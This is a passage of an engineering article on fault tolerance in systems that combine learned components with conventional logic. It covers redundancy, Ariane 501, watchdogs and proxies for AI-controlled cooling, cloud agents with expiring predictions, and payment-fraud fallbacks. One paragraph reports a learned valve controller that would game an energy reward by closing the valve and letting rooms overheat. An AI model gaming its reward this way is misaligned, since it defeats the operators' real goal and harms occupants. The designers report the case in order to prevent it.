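# Avoiding single points of failure in systems that combine machine learning with conventional logic

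## Single points of failure, and why a second copy may not remove them

A single point of failure is an element whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. Examples include the only pump in a cooling circuit and the only power supply for three computers. Engineers have long designed around such elements, mostly by adding spare parts and by checking one part against another. Machine learning introduces a new kind of part. A learned component, such as a neural network, gets its behaviour from training on data. Conventional logic is software or hardware built to follow explicit rules that engineers wrote down, so they can check the finished product against them. Many machines now contain both. For example, a neural network detects a pedestrian in a camera image, and ordinary code turns that detection into a command to the brakes.

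### The arithmetic of a chain

Take a vehicle that steers by camera. The camera sends an image to a learned component. This component runs on the host, the computer that makes the decisions and issues commands. A command then travels over a link to an actuator, here the motor that turns the wheels. All four parts have to work. Suppose each gets through a trip with probability 0.99, and suppose a failure in one has nothing to do with a failure in another. The chance that the whole chain works is then

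0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.96.

Parts that each fail once in a hundred trips make a vehicle that fails about once in twenty-five.

With a second copy of the learned component, the probability that both copies fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand, and the chain's reliability rises from 0.961 to 0.970. Doubling every link raises it to 0.9996.

This result depends on two assumptions. One is that switching from the failed copy to the good one never fails. In a real machine, some device has to detect the failure and make the switch, and the system then depends on that device too. If its reliability is also 0.99, the reliability of the vehicle with two learned components falls back to 0.960, very slightly worse than that of the vehicle with one. Butler (2008), in *A Primer on Architectural Level Fault Tolerance*, written for NASA, warns that mistakes in the logic that manages redundancy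 can create a new single point of failure.

The other assumption is that the channels fail independently. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several channels, so multiplying their small individual failure probabilities greatly underestimates the chance that they fail together. Butler lists software bugs, compiler errors, manufacturing defects, lightning and a shared source of power among such causes.

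### Two channels, three channels, and what happens after a fault

A duplex arrangement runs two channels on the same input and compares the results. If they differ, a comparator blocks the output and shuts the pair down, because a mismatch doesn't show which channel is wrong. Radiation or electrical noise can briefly disrupt a healthy processor, so designers may add a counter that delays permanent shutdown until several mismatches occur in a row. With the figures used above, both channels work on only 98 trips in a hundred, so a duplex system delivers its service less often than a single channel would, but it seldom sends out a wrong command.

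A triplex arrangement has three channels and a voter, which combines their outputs into one command. If one channel fails, the other two can outvote it and the machine keeps working. Where healthy channels give slightly different numbers, the voter can take the middle value. If only one channel is faulty, that value either comes from a good channel or lies between two good values. If each channel works with probability 0.99, at least two of the three work with probability 0.9997, not counting failures of the voter itself.

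Stopping is good enough only if the machine has a safe state, meaning a condition of acceptable risk that the system can hold without further commands from the host. A factory robot can usually stand still safely, but a rocket thirty seconds after lift-off has no safe state. A fail-safe system goes to its safe state after a fault, while a fail-operational system keeps doing its job. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) found that carmakers and researchers use these words inconsistently. Some call a system fail-operational if it keeps only a core function running until the car reaches a safe state. The paper reserves the term for systems that maintain full performance, and calls a system fail-degraded if it continues safely with reduced performance.

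They also insist that each such label holds only for a stated combination of faults, at a stated level of the system. Their example is steering with no mechanical column, in which two electric motors push one steering rack. If motor A develops a fault and a protective mechanism cuts its torque to zero, motor A is fail-safe, but the label for the steering as a whole depends on motor B. If B alone can supply the full range of torque, the steering is fail-operational. If B supplies less, but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If B has also failed, neither motor can steer the car, even though A shut down safely.

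### Ariane 501

That last possibility destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket, which took off from Kourou on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two inertial reference units, devices that measure a launcher's attitude and movement. One was active, and the other ran in parallel as a standby that the main computer would switch to if the active unit failed. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the two units had identical hardware and software.

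The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the unit before launch, which kept running for about 40 seconds of flight although it served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff. The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity, which Ariane 5 builds up five times faster than Ariane 4. At 36.7 seconds after the main engine's ignition command, the standby unit tried to convert this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The value was too large, and the unit's processor shut down. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit failed in the same way and transmitted a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened, and at 39 seconds the launcher broke up.

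Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of overflow but protected only four, partly to keep the processor's workload under a target of 80 per cent. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or a wide margin made an overflow impossible. Nobody tested the unit against the Ariane 5 trajectory, which was not in the specification.

The shutdown followed the specification, which told the unit to stop its processor after any software exception. This rule is sensible for random hardware faults, since a broken chip in one unit is no evidence that the chip in the other is broken. The board traced the rule to a culture in the Ariane programme of "only addressing random hardware failures". But this fault was a design error, and the rule shut down two units whose hardware was working. Both units ran the same program, which was the single point of failure for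 this fault.

The board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best available data, and that the programme reconsider which components were critical, taking single point failures of software into account. ESA's summary of the inquiry, *Ariane 501* (1996), stressed that the board had not blamed the system architecture, and announced that the units would no longer shut down their processors when they detected a fault. Another remedy is dissimilar redundancy, which means building the channels differently so that one flaw is less likely to make them all fail.

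### Silence and error

The main computer had an answer to a failed inertial unit, which was to use the other one. It had no effective answer to a diagnostic pattern arriving in place of flight data. Safety engineers separate such cases early in a design. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, use five headings from an established method for analysing software hazards. For a brake command they would look like this:

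- Omission: the command never arrives.
- Commission: a command arrives when the situation calls for none.
- Early: the command arrives before it should, either by the clock or relative to some other event.
- Late: the command arrives after it should, by the same two measures.
- Value: the command arrives on time and asks for the wrong braking force.

A heartbeat is a regular signal from the host, used to detect omission. If it stops, the receiver treats the host or the link as failed. A watchdog timer works on this principle and can restart the computer or hand control to a backup. A deadline on each command catches lateness in much the same way. But the heartbeat continues normally when a neural network overlooks a pedestrian. Catching a wrong value requires a monitor, a part that checks whether another part's output or the system's state is acceptable, which is much harder to build than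 a timer.

### Why a learned component is harder to guard

The obvious remedy is a second copy of the network. In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) showed one image to a trained network 10,000 times and got the same result every time. They did not test two identical networks side by side because they expected such a pair to reveal only random hardware errors. The Ariane problem recurs here because the second copy has learned the same mistakes as the first.

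So they paired two networks of different design and accepted an answer only when both gave it. On 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, a simple fully connected network misread 1.60 per cent, and a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, misread 0.42 per cent. The two networks gave the same wrong digit in 0.19 per cent of cases, many more than independent errors would produce, and disagreed in another 1.58 per cent. Pairing them more than halved the rate of undetected error compared with the better network alone. But agreement did not guarantee a correct answer, even on digits, which are about the easiest material in machine vision.

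An engineer can check whether conventional logic is correct by going back to the written rules, but for a learned component the training examples are the specification. According to the US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), this specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption that the component behaves smoothly between the examples it has seen. One system that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for a bear, and a test set that also showed bears in snow would not have exposed the problem.

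Errors of this kind depend on the input. A pump wears out over time, whereas the bear classifier fails when someone photographs a dog in winter, and it will fail on that photograph every time. Its error rate therefore depends partly on which photographs it receives, and changes when the conditions of use drift away from the training data, which researchers call distribution shift. Designers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but the National Academies found that the validity of such detectors depends on assumptions that no one can check before deployment. Measuring how well a detector works would require a representative sample of the unfamiliar inputs it will receive in the future.

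It would help if the component indicated when it was uncertain, but most neural networks used for classification have no "don't know" output, as Doran and Reif point out, and will assign some label to any input. The label usually comes with a score between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, Renault and other firms, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) caution that reading this score as confidence is usually a mistake unless someone has calibrated it against separate data. A deliberately altered image can get a wrong label with a high score, and a monitor that relied on the raw score would miss the error.

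All this makes the component's reliability very hard to quantify. Fenn and colleagues report that there is no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of machine-learning components. They mention one group that claims to have done so for a safety-critical aviation application, but that group has not made the essentials of its method public.

Delseny and colleagues point out that developers can measure a network's error on a data set, but safety depends on its error in operation. A theorem by Vapnik and Chervonenkis bounds the gap between the two for simple yes-or-no classification. Without constants and a smaller term, the bound is √(VC/N), where VC measures the complexity of the model and N is the number of training samples. Guaranteeing a gap of no more than 0.00001 for a deep network with a VC of 100,000 would require 100,000 ÷ 0.00001², or 10¹⁵, samples. At one image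 a second, collecting them would take about thirty million years. The bound is known to be loose, and Delseny and colleagues note that tighter ones exist in some cases, so the figure reflects the weakness of the proof more than the amount of data a good network needs. Still, a certifier would want such a proof. The National Academies concluded in 2025 that machine-learning components still fall short of safety-critical standards.

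Even a trustworthy error rate would be in the wrong units, because developers count errors per image and safety engineers count failures per hour. Suppose a pedestrian detector errs once in a thousand cases. Delseny and colleagues calculate that it would fail 0.06 times per hour on a city street with one obstacle a minute. On a country road with one obstacle an hour, the same detector would fail 0.001 times per hour, a sixtieth of the city rate. So nobody has an accepted way to obtain the 0.99 for the learned component in the steering chain.

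### Three basic patterns

If engineers cannot establish how often the learned component fails, they can try to arrange the parts around it so that its failures matter less. Fenn and colleagues describe three basic arrangements, all taken from conventional aviation.

In a single-channel design, the learned component performs the function alone and must meet all of the function's safety requirements. This may be acceptable when those requirements are minimal, but is unlikely to be acceptable when they are any stricter.

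An active channel with a monitor adds a part that checks the component's work and can disconnect its output or mark it as invalid. This design protects mainly against wrong output, and it assumes the machine can do without the function for a while. It is appealing because the monitor can be simple conventional logic, which engineers develop to a stricter assurance level (the rigour demanded in developing a part) than the component it checks. But the easiest checks to write, such as whether a number lies within its permitted range, may not show whether the output is safe in the current situation.

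Pairing a primary component with a backup protects against loss of function. When the primary stops, the backup takes over and may provide the same service or only a minimal one. In its basic form, this pattern relies on the primary to detect its own failure and hand over control, which learned components do badly.

Industry therefore tends to combine the last two, with a monitor that rejects the primary's output and switches to the backup. The monitor and the switch then become possible points of failure themselves. The designer also has to decide how much of the time the backup may be in control, because a backup that flies the aircraft for one minute in ten needs to fly it well.

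## Industrial plant: a conventional controller that takes over when the AI falls silent

A cooling plant already has a backup controller before anyone adds a learned component. In most large buildings, written rules called the Sequence of Operations determine which chillers, pumps and fans run, and give each one a setpoint, a target such as water at 45 °F (about 7 °C). Simple feedback loops then adjust the valves and motors until the plant reaches the target. The rules are dependable but coarse, because nobody can write down the best combination of setpoints for every load and weather condition. A learned component can search for better combinations, and if it fails, the old rules can still cool the building.

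The learned component runs on a host, often in the cloud. It sends commands to a proxy, a simple conventional device that checks each one and passes it on, changes it or replaces it. In a plant, the proxy is typically a programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer that repeats a fixed program many times a second. "Host" and "proxy" are descriptive labels, and the engineers behind the main examples use other terms. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) calls the two parts of Google's system the cloud-based AI and the local control system. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) refers to an agent and a building management system.

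### One cycle of control

1. The proxy sends the host a snapshot of the sensor readings and the time at which it took them.
2. The host works out new setpoints and returns them with that time and a running number.
3. The proxy checks freshness. If the readings behind the command are too old, or the running number has not advanced, it discards the command. (A command may also carry its own expiry time.)
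4. The proxy checks range, comparing each setpoint with a fixed minimum and maximum.
5. The proxy checks the rate of change, comparing each setpoint with the one now in force.
6. The proxy applies the command, clips it to the nearest permitted value, or refuses it.

The conventional rules stay loaded throughout.

Clipping a command to the allowed range suits small errors, while large ones call for refusing it. At one of the sites that Luo and colleagues describe, the chilled-water setpoint had to lie between 40 and 52 °F. A command for 39 is probably a small misjudgement, and the proxy can sensibly apply 40. A command for 400 suggests that something has broken, and clipping it would produce a valid command for 52, the warmest water allowed. Clipping also causes trouble when setpoints are chosen together. The host at that site chose twelve values at once, including water flow and the number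 of pumps, so a proxy that changes one of them creates a combination that the host never assessed.

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits used in a system that adjusts chilled-water valves in hotels. A valve can be 0 to 100 per cent open, and each five-minute command can move it by at most 10 points. Further rules suppress frequent small movements. Training cannot alter any of these limits, and only one process writes to the building's control system. But that process, the limits and the neural network all run on one small computer, so a power supply failure would stop all three. The hotel's separate building management system would then have to carry on without them.

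### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which data-centre staff applied by hand. The staff found that this took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could save energy without it. By 2018 Google had given the system direct control at several sites. Every five minutes it collected readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the combination that used the least energy while meeting its safety constraints. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that the algorithm was managing the cooling "all by itself". According to Google, the local control system checked every instruction against a separate set of constraints before carrying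 it out.

That double check is one of eight safety mechanisms that Gamble and Gao list. The system also discarded actions in which it had low confidence, and it kept the cloud and the plant in constant communication. If software detected that AI control had violated a safety constraint, the plant automatically went to a "neutral state", which Gamble and Gao do not define. A smooth transfer prevented sudden changes. The on-site rules served as a backup, and operators could override the AI at any time.

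Gamble and Gao report that the energy savings grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent after nine months, even though Google had confined the system to a narrow operating range. They do not report how many times the rules took over, and their account leaves unclear whether any handover went wrong. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2018 paper that criticised the larger claim of a 40 per cent saving for the 2016 version, because it lacked peer review and reproducibility.

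Sources differ on whether Google's system uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed until a public primary source establishes it, but Luo and colleagues, many of them at Google or DeepMind, describe the system that way. The proxy's checks apply in either case, because they concern only the setpoints it receives.

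The work by Luo and colleagues is much better documented. With Trane, a building management provider, they ran three-month live experiments at a university and at a complex of shops, restaurants and flats. The learned component used about 9 per cent less energy than Trane's rules at the university and 13 per cent less at the complex. The rules ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to give the learned component control. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned component broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance, or if no command came, either because of a bug or because conflicting constraints had ruled out every action. Staff at either company could also disable AI control by hand, and Trane then had to flip the switch again to restore it. Requiring a manual restart stops a faulty host from regaining control each time it briefly recovers.

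The researchers alternated the two controllers daily to compare them in similar weather. This had the useful side effect that the fallback (whatever takes over when the host is rejected or silent) ran the plant every other day, while many backups get far less use. Based on the savings, a needless handover wastes roughly a tenth of the plant's energy for as long as it lasts, and the building stays cool. Because a false alarm does so little harm, the proxy can reject the host on thin evidence.

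### Heartbeats and watchdogs

Commands from a host can stop arriving for mundane reasons, such as a crashed program or a cut cable. The proxy has to distinguish such a failure from the normal interval between commands, which was five minutes at Google's sites.

The host usually sends a regular heartbeat message to the proxy, which runs a watchdog timer. The timer counts down, resets each time a heartbeat arrives, and triggers the handover if it reaches zero. Engineers normally set it to last longer than two or three heartbeat intervals, so that one lost message does not trigger a handover. The heartbeat should contain a number that changes every time, because a frozen computer may go on repeating its last output. It should also come from the program that computes the setpoints, because a heartbeat from a separate background program can continue for days after the setpoint program has hung.

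Phaidra's *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024) describes the company's own product for industrial cooling, which checks the connection both at the plant and in Phaidra's infrastructure. If the connection drops or a sensor starts to drift, the plant returns to local control. Phaidra gives no test results. The hotel system needs no separate heartbeat because one program calls each learned component every five minutes and detects a failure when a reply is missing.

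A component that still replies may not be working correctly. Ali and colleagues warn that a learned component which restarts with fresh, untrained weights "serves noise while appearing healthy". Their software therefore refuses to start if the saved network does not match the expected design. The component then sends nothing instead of wrong values, and a timer can detect the silence. Shutting down on an error led to the loss of Ariane 501, whose standby ran the same program, but it is much safer when the backup runs different and simpler logic.

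### Three responses to silence

Holding the last command is the least disruptive response, and it happens anyway until the watchdog times out. It suits short gaps in slow processes, but not a host that is filling a tank, because the last command left the inlet valve open and the tank will overflow.

Moving to a fixed default, such as a fully open cooling valve, needs no sensor and hardly any logic, so it still works after most other failures. It can be dangerous in a batch chemical reactor, however, because no single valve position is safe for the whole batch. Full cooling protects the reactor while the reaction is running hot, but early in the batch it may slow the reaction so much that unreacted material builds up and later reacts all at once.

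Handing over to conventional control keeps the process running and responsive to events, but the conventional rules have to suit the current process. If a plant switches a reactor to a new product and engineers update only the host, a handover would steer the reactor towards temperatures chosen for the old product. Rules that nobody uses easily go out of date. The daily alternation at Trane's two sites would have exposed such a problem within about a day.

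Data-centre cooling suits a handover because servers keep producing heat, which makes switching the cooling off unsafe, and because the old rules already controlled the cooling before the AI host was installed. A cautious design uses all three responses in turn. It holds the last command until the watchdog expires, then hands over to the conventional controller, and switches to full cooling if that controller also fails.

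### Handing over without a jump

A conventional feedback loop can start badly if it has been waiting in the background. Many such loops add two terms:

valve opening = K × error + I.

The error is the difference between the measured temperature and the target. K sets how strongly the valve reacts to the error, and I is a running total of past errors. While the host controls the valve, the waiting controller may keep adding to I because it still receives an error it cannot correct.

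Suppose the host has left a cooling valve 40 per cent open, the room is 2 °C too warm, and K is 10 points per degree. The first term is then 20. If I has risen to 55, the controller will open the valve to 75 per cent when it takes over, a jump of 35 points. To prevent this, the proxy resets I to 20 at the switch, so the new controller starts from 40 per cent. Engineers call this bumpless transfer.

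Ali and colleagues use a simpler method, limiting each command to a change of 10 points from the last executed command, whichever controller issued it. Neither controller can therefore begin with a large step. But moving from 40 to 75 per cent would take four steps, with at least 15 minutes between the first and the last. Hotel guests can tolerate that delay, but it may be too long for a hall full of servers.

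### A timing budget

The time available for a handover depends on how fast the process drifts towards its limit. In a hypothetical example, the air in a server hall is 6 °C below its limit when the host falls silent. The host's last command left too little cooling, so the air warms by 0.5 °C a minute and reaches the limit after 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 minutes. The host should send a heartbeat every 30 seconds, and the proxy waits until three are missed, which takes 1.5 minutes. The chillers and pumps need another 5 minutes to deliver more cooling. That leaves 12 − 1.5 − 5 = 5.5 minutes for everything else, including any gradual ramp.

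Small changes use up the remainder:

| Case | Minutes to limit | Detection | Plant response | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 12 | 1.5 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Air warms by 1 °C a minute | 6 | 1.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Only 3 °C of margin at the start | 6 | 1.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| No heartbeat; proxy waits for three missed five-minute commands | 12 | 15 | 5 | −8 |

The last row shows why heartbeats should be much more frequent than commands. The row with 3 °C of margin also matters, because a host that saves energy tends to run the plant close to its limits. Luo and colleagues saw their learned component push the supply water towards its upper limit of 45 °F. A designer should therefore calculate the budget from the warmest state that the proxy permits, since the plant may well be in that state when the host fails.

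### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Learned control of cooling is spreading, but the evidence about its use is patchy. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) finds that operators increasingly use AI for this, but cautions that the reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) says deep reinforcement learning in production-scale data centres "remains in its early stages". One production data centre reported savings of 14 to 21 per cent in 2025, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*. Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes Google's system in the present tense, but says it processes sensor readings every minute, whereas Google said every five minutes, so the article is weak evidence of how the system works today.

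The layered arrangement is still in use. Electronic Design's *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026) reports that safety-critical plants rarely accept a learned component that drives the actuators directly. In a common design, the conventional controller stays in the main loop and the learned component only tunes it. Some evidence suggests that outside correction works better than training alone. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a system that first learned by imitation and then had its actions corrected. It broke thermal limits far less often than systems that relied on penalties during training, although the imitation may explain part of the difference.

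Developers also introduce the host gradually. *LC-Opt* (2025), which presents a test environment for liquid cooling, sets out a path that starts with simulation and writing guardrails, then moves to tests on real control hardware. The learned component next runs in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and computes commands that the plant does not carry out, before it is phased into operation.

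The hotel system has been in shadow mode on 104 units since 19 September 2026. Early results revealed a problem without affecting guests. The controller's commands swung between extremes on one class of room unit that it had never trained on. The fan was off in 23 per cent of the readings from these units, whereas it was always on in the training data. However, shadow mode cannot test the handover, because the learned component is never in control.

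### The guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025 nine security agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies ask operators to provide a failsafe for every process that uses AI, so that the process can revert to traditional automation or manual control. They also advise operators to test for delays and for compatibility with existing equipment, keep control of critical functions wherever the AI runs, and limit how much the AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop.

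The agencies want an AI system to be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. They point out that adding AI creates new ways for the whole plant to fail, and say operators should cover these in their existing safety and incident procedures, along with how to bypass or replace the AI. They also recommend setting thresholds for performance and safety below which the plant goes back to its non-AI system.

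A proxy loaded with the old rules almost exactly meets the request for a failsafe. Google's system follows the advice about humans less closely. Google moved to direct control because approving each recommendation was too much work, and its operators now supervise a system that acts every five minutes. The agencies warn that with active control a problem can escalate before operators notice it, which makes the automatic checks more important.

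The guidance also favors designs that push data out of the plant network without giving the AI lasting access to it. A cloud host, however, needs to send its setpoints back in. A channel that carries only a dozen numbers, each of which the proxy checks, exposes the network much less than a remote login does, but it still adds some risk. The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures for heartbeats, thresholds or handover times.

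### What the proxy cannot catch

Some commands pass every check and still do harm. Luo and colleagues distinguish limits on actions from limits on results. Their system had 59 constraints on actions, such as the permitted range of a setpoint, which conventional logic can guarantee. It also had 24 constraints on later sensor readings, which nobody could guarantee because the outcome depends on the weather, the load and commands already given. Ali and colleagues found an example while designing the reward for their learned controller. If they rewarded it for using less energy than a target, its best strategy was to close the valve and let the room overheat. Limits on actions would allow this, because a closed valve is within the permitted range and the controller can close a fully open valve in ten permitted steps. They removed that reward and added a rule that takes control away when violations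 become too frequent, although the rule acts only after the room has become uncomfortable.

A faulty sensor shared by host and proxy can mislead both. At one of Trane's sites, the thermometer inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, although the two should have roughly agreed. The learned component compensated for the difference. When the limit for the main pipe was 45 °F, it set the chiller to 47 °F, and the main pipe's thermometer read 45 °F. This was the right setting if that thermometer was accurate. If it was reading 2 °F low, the water was really at 47 °F, and neither the learned component nor the constraint check would have detected the error. The conventional rules would use the same false reading after a handover. Detecting the error requires a separate thermometer or a check that compares readings that should agree.

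The proxy can also fail by itself. People have to write its limits, and they may get them wrong. The facility managers at Trane's sites had never had to express their constraints so exactly, and the team found sensors whose units differed from those in the constraint definitions. A proxy that compares Celsius readings with a Fahrenheit limit will let nearly everything through, even if it runs exactly as programmed.

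If the proxy stops altogether, the fallback may stop too. In Trane's buildings, a single building management system checked the commands, switched between the two controllers and ran the conventional rules. If that system failed, a second host, or several hosts commanding one proxy, would not help, and neither would a watchdog timer running inside it. An independent over-temperature switch could start reserve cooling without either computer, provided it has its own sensor and power supply.

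## Cloud servers: predictions that expire

A cooling plant has minutes to deal with a host that stops communicating, but on a cloud server, a learned component may predict how many processor cores a customer will need over only the next 25 milliseconds. After that, the prediction is useless. The receiving program can't tell how old a prediction is from the number alone, so designers can attach an expiry time, after which the program must ignore the prediction and do something safe instead.

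Each server in a large cloud runs many small management programs, called agents, alongside customers' software. In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) counted 77 agents on Microsoft's Azure servers. They install updates, look for faults and divide up processors, memory and power. All of them followed fixed rules or offline analysis, but the researchers judged that 35 per cent could benefit from learning on the server itself. SOL (Safe On-node Learning) is their framework for building agents that learn this way.

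Cloud servers are an awkward setting for machine learning. The model learns from whatever the customer is running, so nobody can test the finished model before it is deployed. Agents also get few resources and run at lower priority than the customers' programs. One fault-checking agent, for example, may use 1 per cent of the processor and 200 megabytes of memory. When the server is busy, an agent may stall for an arbitrary time. A lack of response can therefore be normal on a cloud server, whereas in a plant it usually means that something has broken.

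### Two loops instead of one

SOL splits every agent into a Model and an Actuator. The Model collects data, learns and makes predictions. The Actuator is conventional logic that changes the setting on the machine, and its role is roughly that of the proxy in a plant. The Model and the Actuator run in separate threads, which the operating system schedules independently. The Model puts its predictions in a queue, and the Actuator takes them out.

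The Actuator acts as soon as a prediction arrives, or after a maximum wait that the developer sets. If no prediction arrives in time, SOL calls the same control function with an empty value, and the developer has to decide in advance what the agent does in that case. The Actuator can therefore respond without determining whether the Model is slow or hung. It also uses few resources, so it can often keep running when the server has too little spare capacity for the Model.

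### The safeguards

SmartOverclock, one of the researchers' three agents, shows how the safeguards work together. It runs a customer's processor cores faster than normal when the extra speed helps. Once a second, it measures how many instructions the cores are completing and picks one of three frequencies: 1.5 GHz (the normal setting in the tests), 1.9 GHz or 2.3 GHz. One time in ten, it picks at random to keep learning. A bad choice wastes electricity and may wear out the hardware, but 1.5 GHz is always acceptable.

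The first safeguard is a validation function that checks every reading and sends only valid ones to the model. SmartOverclock rejects any instruction count below zero or above what the chip could physically complete. If too few readings pass within the time allowed, SOL skips that round of learning and sends the Actuator a default prediction.

A second function checks the model by comparing the reward SmartOverclock received from overclocking with the reward expected at normal speed. When the average difference over the last ten rounds falls below a threshold, SOL replaces the model's predictions with defaults. The model keeps learning while its predictions are blocked, so it can recover and return to service.

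Default predictions come from a simple rule that should be safe even if it is inefficient. For SmartOverclock, the rule is to use 1.5 GHz.

Every prediction has an expiry time, even a default, since defaults may also depend on recent readings. SmartOverclock's Actuator waits up to five seconds for an unexpired prediction and, if none arrives, sets the cores to 1.5 GHz.

Another check does not use the model and instead measures the agent's effect on the machine. SmartOverclock calculates the share of processor cycles that do useful work, leaving out those in which the processor is halted or stalled. If the 90th percentile of this share over the past 100 seconds is low, a mitigation function returns the cores to normal speed, because running them faster would only waste power. SOL also suspends the Actuator's usual loop until the measurement recovers.

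The last function, clean-up, kills the agent and restores the machine. It must be safe to run twice and must not depend on any information the agent holds, so that operations staff who know nothing about the agent's code can use it when an agent has hung or crashed. They may well need to use it, because SOL's own timers run in the same process as the agent. If that process dies while the cores are at 2.3 GHz, no timer remains to return them to 1.5 GHz, and something outside the process has to run the clean-up. SOL also relies on the server's clock, so if the clock stopped, SOL would keep treating old predictions as valid.

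### What happened when things broke

The other two agents manage cores and memory. SmartHarvest lends a customer's idle cores to another program and has to return them before the customer needs them. It predicts demand every 25 milliseconds, and after 100 milliseconds without a valid prediction it returns all the cores. SmartMemory moves less-used data from fast memory to slower, cheaper memory. When its prediction is late, it moves nothing. If more than 20 per cent of memory accesses then go to the slower memory, the check on the agent's effect moves the most-used data back.

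Wang and colleagues tested the agents on a single server and mostly introduced the faults deliberately:

| Agent | Fault | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartOverclock | 5% of readings out of range | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| SmartOverclock | Model always picks the top frequency for a disk-bound program | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| SmartOverclock | Model stalls for 30 seconds as the program goes idle | 36% more power | 3% more power |
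| SmartHarvest | Model learns from periods when the customer had no spare cores | Up to 40% longer response times | Well under 10% longer |
| SmartHarvest | Model stalls for 1 second as demand rises | Up to 30% longer response times | Increase up to three times smaller |
| SmartMemory | Program that keeps changing its memory use | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time, with all safeguards on |

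The response times are for the slowest 1 per cent of requests. In another test, a broken SmartHarvest model consistently underestimated demand, and the model check reduced the harm by up to a factor of four.

The two stalls test expiry most directly. An agent that waited for its model kept overclocking an idle program for the full 30 seconds, while SOL's Actuator stopped waiting after five.

SmartMemory's results show why a check on the machine alone is not enough. With only that check on, the agent recovered immediately from sudden changes. But about 800 seconds into the run, the model became inaccurate for several rounds in a row, and the check took minutes to undo the damage. When the model check was also on, the bad predictions never reached the Actuator.

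The safeguards added little code. The original SmartHarvest had about 1,900 lines, and the SOL version with every safeguard has 1,990. But the same people chose the faults and wrote the defences, and they tuned most of the thresholds by experiment. The results are therefore good evidence that the safeguards work against faults a developer has thought of, but weaker evidence that they work against other faults.

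### Later use

There is little public evidence of later use. *Improving cloud efficiency with online learning* (Wang, 2022), by SOL's first author, presents the framework with the same three kinds of agent. It is unclear whether Azure ever ran SOL in production.

Microsoft later built another overclocking system, which Stojkovic, Misra and colleagues (2024), in *SmartOClock*, tested on 36 servers. The company also set up a two-rack cluster in Azure for experiments with production software. The paper doesn't cite SOL, although Ricardo Bianchini is an author of both. In the newer system, a central program periodically (weekly, for example) works out how much power each server may draw. Unlike SOL's predictions, this budget never expires, so the server uses it until a new one arrives.

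If every server had to consult the central program before overclocking, that program's failure would stop overclocking everywhere. An outdated budget is tolerable because a separate system monitors each rack's total power. It sends a warning when the rack nears its limit, and power capping slows the processors if the rack exceeds it. A permission can safely remain in force after the program that granted it fails if an independent system enforces the limit. SOL's agents have less protection of this kind, so their predictions need to expire.

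### When no default is harmless

SmartOverclock can always go back to 1.5 GHz, but a company that screens payments for fraud has no equivalent safe setting. If its model fails, refusing every payment turns away honest customers, and approving every payment gives criminals a reason to wait for the next outage. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes how Trustly, a payments company, handles this. Trustly scores each payment using data from the customer's bank, and its fallback is another learned component.

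The design covers four types of failure. The data may be missing because a bank's system is down, or they may arrive corrupted. The model may be unavailable, or it may take too long on some requests, as happens when traffic jumps on a weekend of American football.

Suppose the main model uses three groups of inputs, A, B and C, and the source of A fails. A backup that also needs A fails too, however different its algorithm is. This is a common-cause failure, like the one that disabled both of Ariane's inertial units. Trustly therefore trains a separate model to make the best use of B and C alone. The company can measure that model's accuracy in advance, whereas nobody can predict how well the main model would perform without A.

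Three groups allow six such models: AB, AC, BC, A, B and C. Polleti and colleagues give the general number as N factorial, which is right for three groups but not for larger numbers. The correct formula is 2^N − 2, because each group is either included or left out, and the cases "all" and "none" don't count. Ten groups would allow 1,022 models, far too many to maintain. Polleti and colleagues advise dropping any model that a simpler one can match. If C alone does as well as B and C together, the model that uses only C is the better one to keep, because it also works when B is unavailable.

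The fallbacks come in a fixed order:

1. If a group of inputs is missing, use the model trained without it.
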